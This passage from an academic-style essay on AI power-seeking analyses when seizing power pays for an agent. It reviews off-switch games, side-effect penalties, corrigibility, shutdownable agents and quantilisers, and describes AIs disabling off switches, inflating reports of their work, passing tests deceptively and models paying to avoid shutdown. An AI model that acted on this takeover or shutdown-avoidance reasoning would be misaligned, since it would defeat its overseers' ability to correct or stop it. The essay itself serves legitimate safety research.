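A company could end up in a similar position through ordinary delegation. One AI drafts the quarterly plan, another negotiates with suppliers, and many more write software, while managers approve whatever looks good. If each AI has learned to make its work look better than it is, the managers may gradually lose track of what the company is doing, even if no AI looks more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman accept that short-term systems can carry many risks. But their assurance about long-term goals applies to each system separately, so people could check every AI's preference horizon without finding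 the problem.

### The 2022 forecast against 2026 agents

One of Barak and Edelman's premises is out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. Companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematical problems and to write and test software over many steps.

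Their main prediction has held up better. They didn't define "short-term" by how long a task takes, so 27 hours of programming that ends in an automatic test still counts as short-term. The rapid growth in METR's figures is for tasks like this, with checkable answers, where they expected AI to do best.

Models still trail people on work that depends on judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

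Horizons on everyday work seem to be much shorter than on benchmarks too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google about how AI performs on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. (METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so it isn't directly comparable with either.)

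These results fit the forecast but do little to confirm the reasoning behind it. If chaos were the obstacle, models should struggle most where the outcome depends on distant and unpredictable events. Scoring a philosophical argument requires no prediction, and designing an evaluation requires very little. A simpler explanation is that judgement is hard to train because there is no answer key, in which case better training could close the gap. The improvement in evaluation design within a year also supports this explanation. A fairer test of the claim about chaos would be to let something like the two rival firms compete for several years.

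## Can one of the three make up for another?

In the discounting example, an agent with little patience could still gain from a takeover if it was quick enough, so its skill could make up for its short horizon. If this is common, designers who limit one part of an agent may fail to make it safer because another part makes up for the limit. A simple inequality shows when this can happen.

### When does seizing power pay?

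An agent has T steps and makes one unit of output at each step, and its objective rewards only output. It could instead spend the first a steps gaining resources and making nothing, then make m units at each remaining step. Gaining the resources may involve actions its objective penalises, such as deceiving people, and c is the total penalty for them.

Working normally scores T, while seizing resources scores m(T − a) − c. Seizing therefore pays when

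T > (m·a + c)/(m − 1).

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the inequality. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

| Multiplier m | Steps needed, a | Cost in the objective, c | Seizing pays if T is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 111 steps |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 11 steps |
| 10 | 100 | 900 | 211 steps |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 101 steps |

The horizon is T, and c includes the agent's scruples. A more powerful search lowers a by finding a quicker route, so seizing becomes worthwhile at a shorter horizon, as the second row shows. Scruples lengthen the horizon needed, as the third row shows. With m = 10, one extra step of horizon offsets 9 units of scruple, and a route one step shorter offsets 10.

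In the last row, a much larger prize makes the same scruple almost irrelevant. But no prize can bring the threshold below a, because T is a fixed end date.

### A goal that asks for very little

An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to keep acting after it has reached that goal. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and could keep recounting them. *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same argument about an AI that is supposed to make one million paperclips and then stop. The AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so counting again always raises its expected score a little. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a goal that also penalises plans with very wide effects on the world.

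Suppose the agent has finished making its paperclips and assigns a one-in-a-million probability to having miscounted them. A successful takeover would let it remove that uncertainty, but if the takeover failed, people would destroy the paperclips. The takeover therefore improves the agent's prospects only if its chance of failure is below one in a million.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith makes a similar point about an agent that wants a single paperclip. If taking over the world to recheck the paperclip carried even a 1% chance of losing it, the takeover would be much less appealing. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little risk or effort Bostrom assumes a takeover would involve.

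An agent with a very modest goal can still be dangerous, but only if it has an unlimited planning horizon and a search powerful enough to find a way to take over with almost no risk. Even then, a deadline would remove the danger, for example if the objective depended only on whether a million paperclips existed at midnight.

### One step ahead

The inequality covers agents that have to gain power before they can use it, but some agents may already have it. For example, a missile-defence system might be able to launch missiles at foreign cities and score each action by how many possible threats remain one minute later. Its planning horizon is only a minute and it chooses from a handful of actions, but it may still start a war.

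This agent has a = 0 and c = 0 in the inequality, so seizing is the better option for it at any horizon. A catastrophe therefore doesn't always require a long horizon, though it may if the agent first has to collect the means. A longer horizon could even make this agent safer, because it would then take into account the missiles fired in return.

The case also shows that an agent can cause a catastrophe with little search if its designers have put a dangerous action on a short list of options. Removing that action would make the system much safer without changing its objective or horizon.

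### A satisficer that builds a maximiser

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, so it seems to search less hard than a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this offers little protection if the agent can rewrite itself. A maximiser with the same objective would do at least as well by that objective, so the satisficer can reach its threshold by becoming one, which may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

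A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she turns herself into a maximiser first, she will turn down the 9 and get 10 when she wins, which raises her expected total to 9.

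Other commenters objected that this depends on how we define a satisficer. If Sally could choose a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. If her utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips, she would value 9 and 10 equally and gain nothing by rewriting herself to refuse the 9. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to change, although it still could under its decision rule.

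These objections weaken the claim that satisficers want to become maximisers, but another commenter raised a worry that they don't resolve. An easy way to meet a modest target may be to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may then carry on after the satisficer has met its target.

Satisficing protects people only if a harmless plan meets the agent's threshold and the agent chooses that plan. With m = 10, a = 100 and T = 1,000, working scores 1,000 and seizing scores 9,000 before any deduction for scruples. A satisficer with a threshold of 800 could choose either, while one with a threshold of 5,000 would have to seize.

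### A good objective with a strong search and a long horizon

Whether a good objective can make any amount of search and any planning horizon safe depends on how the objective counts the harm. A one-off penalty has to be at least (m − 1)T − m·a to make seizing unprofitable. With m = 10 and a = 100, that is 8,000 units at T = 1,000 and 89,000 at T = 10,000. A fixed penalty therefore no longer deters the agent once the horizon is long enough, which is one way to get what Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

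An objective that also counts what people lose at every step after the takeover does better. If it deducts 9 units a step, the agent nets only 1 unit a step after seizing, the same as it would get by working, so it never makes up for the time it spent on the takeover, however long its horizon. If the objective deducts only 8 units a step, the agent gains more by seizing than by working once its horizon exceeds 200 steps. At 8.9 units, the horizon must exceed 1,100 steps. An objective that slightly undercounts the loss may therefore be safe in an agent with a long horizon but become dangerous if that horizon is extended.

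An absolute prohibition would work at any horizon, as long as it covered the right actions. Tarsney accepts that an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, so we couldn't be certain that it would seek it. But if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, Tarsney thinks an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That is a good reason not to expect such an aversion to appear by chance, but it applies less to agents whose designers try to train one in.

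Tarsney also allows that future agents may share human values well enough to use any power they gain benignly. Search power and patience would then be advantages, because the agent would find better ways to help people and would care about harms that took decades to appear.

### Where one part ends and the next begins

A change in the horizon can sometimes exactly cancel a change in the objective, and vice versa, although the inequality treats the two as separate. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes an agent choosing between two routes. The left route gives a reward of 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, while the right route gives nothing now and 2 at the next step. The agent goes right only if its discount factor γ is above 1/3.

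We can still make an agent with γ = 0.1 go right by multiplying the second step's rewards by ten, which cancels the discount. Left is then worth 1 and right is worth 2, as they would be to an agent that didn't discount. Tessler and Mannor prove that for any two discount factors, there is a substitute reward that makes the best behaviour under one factor the same as the best behaviour under the other with the original reward, though the substitute may have to change from step to step.

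Even an agent with γ = 0 can behave as if it were far-sighted. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten an agent's horizon and replace the missing part with an estimate of the long-run value of each state. The new reward is

r + (1 − λ)·γ·E[h(s′)],

and the new discount factor is λγ. Here r is the original reward, h(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the original horizon remains. At λ = 0, the agent considers only its next action. If h is exactly right, it still chooses as well as an agent that looks indefinitely far ahead.

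Cheng and colleagues wanted to speed up training, but their method also affects safety. If money and computers help with later goals, a reward that includes an accurate h gives the agent credit for getting them now. Designers who set γ to 0 and train on such a reward have moved the long horizon and the incentive to gain power into the objective.

A discount factor γ can also describe the agent's environment rather than its preferences. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that γ can represent a constant chance of termination that the agent can't affect. An agent that doesn't discount but faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step ranks plans the same way as an agent with γ = 0.99.

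The two agents have the same formula, but they would behave differently if they could influence the risk of shutdown. The first could double its expected working life, from 100 steps to 200, by halving the risk, which could give it a reason to interfere with an off switch. The second would have no risk to reduce if nobody was threatening to shut it down.

Planning depth is part of search, but it is not always visible when an agent acts. Chess programs traditionally calculate many moves ahead during a game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks that instead learned to predict the value of each legal move from 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. It reports that the best of them reached a rating of 2895 in online blitz against people, without explicit search during play.

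Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the same program was rated only 2299 in a tournament against chess engines. They trained a different network further by having it play against itself, which raised its accuracy on puzzles with a forced mate in four moves from 77% to 81%. This network chose each move in a single pass, without searching through possible replies, but much of the search had taken place earlier, when another program played the games from which the network first learned.

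Limiting how many steps ahead an agent calculates when it acts therefore doesn't necessarily limit how far-sighted its behaviour is. The three-part division is still useful, because agents that behave alike in familiar situations can differ in new ones. If a new route to power opens, an agent that looks far ahead may work out that it leads somewhere valuable. An agent that relies on a fixed h will take the route only if h scores the first step highly.

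### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith offers a fuller model, with three groups of conditions, of when an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend.

- Agency: the AI can make and compare plans, its behaviour actually comes from this planning, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
- Motivation: the AI cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a long enough time for power to be useful.
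- Incentives: going rogue is better, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith divides the incentives further using the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her satisfaction is how much she likes her present job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal. Her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid the outcomes of a failed theft. She also has to consider her chance of success, which Carlsmith puts at about even.

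We can add these factors to the inequality. Let p be the chance of success, f the penalty for failure and s the amount the agent gets at each step from its best alternative. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with no further output, seizing pays when

p·m·(T − a) − c − (1 − p)·f > s·T.

With m = 10, a = 100, s = 1 and no penalties, a 50% chance of success raises the threshold from 111 steps to 125, and a 20% chance raises it to 200. At 10%, seizing is never the better choice. In general, no horizon is long enough if p·m is no greater than s, whether because the odds are too poor or because the alternative is too good.

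Much of the disagreement about takeover is about how much an AI would value the peaceful alternative. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 post argued that an AI could sell its labour and gather wealth lawfully, without the losses and risks of a violent takeover. Making a takeover easier wouldn't settle whether an AI would attempt one, because the advantage of taking over rather than compromising might also shrink. Another commenter expected the peaceful alternative to be worth almost nothing to an AI, because its values would barely overlap with ours.

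According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover avoids these details by assuming that the AI can take over very easily and in many ways. Failure aversion then hardly matters, because the AI is almost certain to succeed. Inhibitions matter less too, because it can probably find a route that doesn't trigger them. Even a slight ambition is enough to motivate a takeover. In the inequality, p approaches 1 while a, c and f approach 0, and if s stays at 1, seizing is worthwhile at almost any horizon for any m above 1.

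Carlsmith thinks an AI might gain this kind of advantage if capabilities rose very quickly, but he doesn't take it for granted, since other powerful AIs would probably exist by then. He also suspects that inhibitions would be harder to get around than the classic argument assumes. If training could reliably instil prohibitions on lying, hacking, manipulating people and doing anything people would disapprove of, together they might block most routes.

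### Necessary conditions and trade-offs

In Carlsmith's model, the kind of power-seeking he describes requires both the agency and the motivation conditions. An AI that never considers going rogue won't choose to do so, however ambitious it is. But the factors within the incentive condition can make up for one another. Greater ambition can outweigh a stronger inhibition, and better odds of success can outweigh a greater fear of failure.

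If all the conditions are necessary, designers need to remove only one, and they can choose whichever is easiest to check. They could also try to remove several in case one attempt fails. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in a thousand, provided the failures were independent. They might not be, since an AI that recognised it was being tested could appear to pass all three. Safeguards against power-seeking would also not make the missile-defence system safer, because it already has the power it needs.

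If the factors can substitute for one another, a limit on one may stop working when another changes. Suppose designers find that an agent needs 100 steps to seize power, and they limit its horizon to 100 steps so that it has nothing to gain by trying. If the next version needs only ten steps, seizing power scores 900 and working still scores 100. The designers would have to add scruples worth 800 units to cancel the advantage, even though neither the objective nor the horizon had changed.

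Substitution can also help the designers, because several modest improvements may together be enough. Better security lowers the agent's chance of success and makes gaining power take longer, while imperfect training may still give the agent some scruples. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Few people could be trusted with unlimited power, but crime prevention rarely depends on this because most people never have such power.

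## If the objective is the problem, what would make the agent safe?

Nobody knows how to write an objective that covers everything people value, so designers who blame the objective mostly look for one that does little harm when it is wrong. They can make the agent uncertain about what people want, penalise it for side effects, rank obedience above its task, or remove its preference for running longer. All four proposals change what the objective rewards, but some also depend on limits to the agent's search or horizon.

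### An agent that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes three principles for building machines, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) formalises these principles as a game in which a person and a robot share an objective that only the person knows.

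*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed why such a robot might let people switch it off. In Russell's example, as Neth (2025) retells it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes in the 60% of cases where she would benefit, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If she refuses, Rob learns that the booking would have been a mistake.

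Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of this table shows how often Alice's answer would have to be wrong or misheard before Rob did better by not asking.

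| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book now | Ask first, if answers are reliable | Rob stops asking if errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a capable agent will study people until it sees no reason to defer to any of them, then dismiss every objection as it would a toddler's. An agent that expects to reach that point may resist shutdown even earlier, so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipate it, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off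 switch, consult those sources and then decide.

This would matter little if the robot always ended up with the right answer. But suppose Rob's programmers assumed that Alice cares only about price and comfort. Rob could learn her tastes in both perfectly and become certain that the booking is good for her. If she then refuses it because the hotel mistreats its staff, Rob cannot represent her reason and treats her refusal as a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, presents scenarios where similar mistakes by programmers remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on less, such as one small, verified module.

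Neth adds that some agents may not want the information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and one that doubts its ability to learn correctly may sometimes do better by refusing free information.

Current training methods could also make people look less reliable than they are. Raters who train language models usually have to pick one of two answers, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare will seem irrational, because she may choose differently next time. They also show that if people reason imperfectly, a robot will stay under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what people want.

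Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot lost more of its usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

This proposal changes only the objective, but the protection it gives depends on the agent's search power and planning horizon. An agent with stronger search can find more ways to learn about people without asking them, and one with a longer horizon has more time to benefit from what it learns.

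### Penalties for side effects

A robot crossing a room might kick a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to forbid it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a penalty that doesn't require designers to list such accidents. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. For an action a in state s, the agent receives

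R(s, a) − (λ/Z) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

R is the task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i is the best discounted score the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i after the action. The sum runs over all auxiliary goals, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a scaling factor, such as the total of the Q_i after doing nothing.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. A short cut through an expensive machine would leave it able to score 10, 4 and 0. The total change is 16 out of 30, so the penalty is 0.53λ. If the short cut earns a reward of 1 before the penalty, and the long way round earns 0.9 with no penalty, the robot goes the long way whenever λ is above about 0.19.

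The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what people want. Turner found that even randomly generated goals made agents in small grid worlds behave cautiously while still doing their task. The method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, without making the agents worse at their task. The hope is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one, once its designers have corrected their mistake.

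Although the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, Turner says the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents an agent from seizing power.

One reason, judging by the formula, is that Q_i already includes whatever the agent could achieve by seizing power later. Suppose a takeover needs 100 steps and is the best way to serve every auxiliary goal. Taking the next step towards it, instead of waiting, only brings the payoff one step closer. At γ = 0.99 this raises each Q_i by about 1%, so the penalties for the whole takeover add up to roughly λ. At γ = 0.999 they add up to about 0.1λ. The takeover in the previous section's example, with m = 10 and a = 100, gained 8,000 units over 1,000 steps, so λ would have to be enormous to prevent it. A λ that large would also discourage ordinary work, which nearly always changes some of the Q_i a little.

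The penalty is therefore better at stopping the agent from breaking things than at stopping it from taking power already within its reach. It does change the content of the objective, but it may stop restraining the agent if the agent's search finds an easy way to take over or its planning horizon lengthens.

### Putting obedience first

Another approach is to reward obedience directly. In a 2015 paper, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. According to Thorstad's summary of their requirements, it must also avoid deceiving or manipulating the programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

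Their paper explored a method called indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's objective so that being shut down is worth as much to it as carrying on. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. It wouldn't resist being shut down, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working either, and might dismantle it for spare parts.

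In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers environments where the agent can shut down and score nothing, or tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the highest genuine reward from then on, and where some disasters also earn it a positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward, added up over time, makes an agent corrigible in all such environments.

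Nayebi's alternative uses five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes (with a version of Turner's penalty) and doing the task. The agent adds them up, weighted so that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one.

Suppose the weights are 400, 300, 250, 210 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. An agent that acts without approval drops from +1 to −1 on the first score, which lowers its total by 800. The most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together is 730, so it waits. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent learns these scores imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failing grows in proportion to the error.

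The guarantee for a series of decisions needs much more. An agent that earns a reward each time it waits for approval could gain by staying switched on to collect more rewards. To rule out such incentives, Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. But the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and M is more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1.

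At that γ, an outcome two steps away counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. The proof for many decisions therefore covers only agents that give almost no weight to the future, and Thornley expects such agents to be nearly useless. Nayebi's scheme may still work at a higher γ, but this theorem doesn't show this. The theorem depends on a severely limited horizon as well as on the agent's objective.

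The approval rule also limits the effect of the search, because the agent can compare any number of plans but carries out only those a person has approved. This helps as long as people can judge the plans, but an agent could describe a plan entirely in true sentences and still leave its overseer with no idea what the plan would lead to.

Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem with weights by giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading shutdown, however long the horizon. They argue that the agent must prefer shutting down only when a person tells it to, and they admit that this preference is hard to learn from preference data.

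Strict priority also makes an agent too cautious when nothing is certain. A delivery robot that put receiving the stop signal above everything else would not enter a tunnel if there was even a tiny chance of losing the signal inside. Designers could tell it to ignore risks below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold, and a capable agent might find many risks below it worth taking.

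### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's theorems on why shutdown is hard assume that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. The agent would have preferences between courses of events that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between those that end at different times. Given a free choice, it would pick a shutdown time at random and then do as well as it could until then.

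Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. One extra fact was enough to make the indifferent fact-finder in the earlier example prefer the long life, but Thornley's agent would still lack a preference.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe how to train this. An agent in a small grid collects coins before it is due to shut down, and can press a button to get more time. It faces the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. On the i-th attempt, a coin worth c earns

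λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has pressed the button on all of its first four attempts. On the fifth, the best long run earns 0.81 and the best short run earns 1.23. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between the lengths, and its best policy is to choose each with probability one half.

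In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to do this in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks and tested them on 200 grids the agents hadn't seen. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly even choice between two lengths, these agents scored about 0.75. The share of available coins they collected in the time they had chosen was also at least 11% higher than that of conventionally trained agents. This may be because acting at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

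It is less clear whether the training works on language models. Cullen and colleagues first reported almost perfect results for one model, but later found that the order of the options partly explained some of their results. In October 2026 they published new experiments on four models, with the order randomised.

One set of questions tested whether a model would accept lower scores to make early shutdown less likely. In one, a model is writing a legal brief that will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The chance of early shutdown is 65%, and the chance of late shutdown is 35%. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. Doing so raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. Thornley's agent would refuse because the brief scores lower whether shutdown comes early or late.

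The new training reduced how often the models paid by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B still paid 68% of the time, down from 87%, and Gemma 4 12B paid 93% of the time. The reductions were larger, at 17 to 27 points, when the benefit of paying was small. The models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain, so it is encouraging that the effect carried over to risky choices. But the training still failed in most trials, so it is far from a safeguard that people could rely on.

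Thorstad objects that the new agent loses too much performance. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 100, it averages 51, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but their measure of usefulness doesn't capture it because it compares the agent only with others that had the same amount of time.

Thornley replies that people will mostly use such agents where every plan carries some chance of early and late shutdown. There, under some further conditions, the agent acts as if it couldn't affect those chances and does its work. This answers much of Thorstad's objection, but a delivery robot of this kind still wouldn't take a slower route to avoid vandals who might destroy it, even if its owner would want it to.

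The proposal changes the objective without shortening the horizon, since the agent can plan as far ahead as it likes within each length. It removes the agent's reason to run for longer, but not its reason to gain power. In the previous section's example, an agent certain to run for 1,000 steps would still do better by spending the first 100 seizing resources. People would have to notice this and switch the agent off, and might have to deal with any other agents it had built in the meantime.

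## If the search is the problem, what would make the agent safe?

Designers who blame the search can leave the objective imperfect and limit how hard the agent pursues it. The simplest limit is a threshold for what counts as good enough, but a satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets the threshold, may still pick a takeover. The better proposals also keep the agent's behaviour close to something people already trust, usually human behaviour.

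### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best known of these designs, the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would start from a trusted source of plans, such as the trades a human broker might make, along with the probability that the broker would make each one. It would rank the trades by expected profit, keep the top fraction q, and pick one at random in proportion to the broker's probabilities. At q = 100% it imitates the broker. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the broker might conceivably do.

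Let D(a) be the probability that the source picks plan a, and let c(a) be the harm the plan does that the objective doesn't count, which is never below zero. The quantiliser picks a with probability D(a)/q if the plan is in the top fraction and never picks it otherwise. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source. Multiplying each plan's probability by its harm and adding up gives

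expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the source.

If the broker would cause a crash once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the trades that cause crashes are the most profitable and all fall in the top 1%, and nobody has to know in advance which trades they are.

No other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's proof. If a strategy makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the source does, all the hidden harm might lie in that plan, and the strategy would do more harm than the bound allows.

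The bound also applies to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work. A quantiliser with q = 1% does this at most 100 times as often as the people whose actions it samples from. That is reassuring if those people would almost never do it, but if they are programmers who hand one job in a hundred to an AI agent, the bound allows the quantiliser to hand over every job.

### Where the bound runs out

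The derivation assumes that the objective leaves out only harms. Suppose nine of the broker's plans in ten do 10 units of good that the objective misses, while the tenth does 90 units of harm. The broker's average is zero, which looks safe. But if the harmful plans are also the most profitable, a quantiliser with q = 10% picks only harmful plans. Carey extends the bound to cases where the uncounted good has a known ceiling, but shows that if the uncounted good and harm are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

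Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the source. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its proxy objective rewarded leaning forwards, so a conventionally trained agent leaned over and fell. The quantilisers beat the conventional agents on the true goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied.

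The guarantee also weakens as the agent makes more choices. With a limit of one chance in 10,000 per choice, the bound on the expected number of catastrophes reaches one after 10,000 choices, so it no longer rules out even a certain catastrophe. The broker would have run a risk of about 1% over the same period.

Plans with many steps are worse. Suppose seizing power takes ten steps, and a person would take each of them one time in 100, independently of the others. The chance that a person takes all ten is one in 10^20. A quantiliser that makes a fresh selection at every step with q = 1% can be up to 100 times as likely as a person to take each step, so it could take all ten with certainty and seize power without any single choice breaking the bound.

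The remedy is to select once among whole plans, which would keep the chance below one in 10^18. But the number of whole plans grows exponentially with their length, so an agent can't list and rank them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a way round this in environments with finitely many states, like those in Turner and colleagues' theorems. It treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty that builds up step by step, and gives a method for finding the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Designers would still need a trusted source for such long plans, which the paper doesn't supply.

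### The KL penalty as a softer version

Companies that train language models already use a relative of this idea. The KL penalty that kept GPT-2 fluent while it learned to write obscenities is an example. The trained model π tries to maximise

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines of calculus. The best π gives each answer a probability proportional to

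π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets KL-penalised training as updating beliefs, with the original model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence.

A quantiliser multiplies the probability of every plan it keeps by 1/q, whereas the KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score and has no fixed ceiling. The divergence is also an average, so a single large change may barely affect it. A quantiliser with q = 1% has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from its source, and can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Another agent with the same divergence could raise it to 38%. A KL-penalised model would reach 38% if the disaster scored about 13.3β more than everything else, which is quite possible when the reward is badly wrong about the disaster.

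Choosing β is difficult in practice. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored a fixed penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the agent never learned anything, so they switched to a hard limit on total divergence.

Similar limits can apply when a trained model answers questions, as with the penalty that Yu and colleagues added to best-of-n. Even without a penalty, best-of-n obeys the quantiliser's bound, since picking the best of 512 answers can't make any answer more than 512 times as likely. But the bound protects only against answers the model almost never gives. It didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on one of Yu and colleagues' tests, where wrong answers were common to begin with.

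### Is the trusted source safe?

Nobody has a formula for what a trustworthy person would do, so developers use a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution removes much of the protection.

Suppose a careful operator would never open a certain valve, but a model of the operator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that matches the model, opening the valve one time in 1,000, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operator. A quantiliser using the same model with q = 1% could open it one time in ten. Any well-calibrated predictor has to give some probability to actions it has never seen people take, and the agent searches those actions for whichever scores best.

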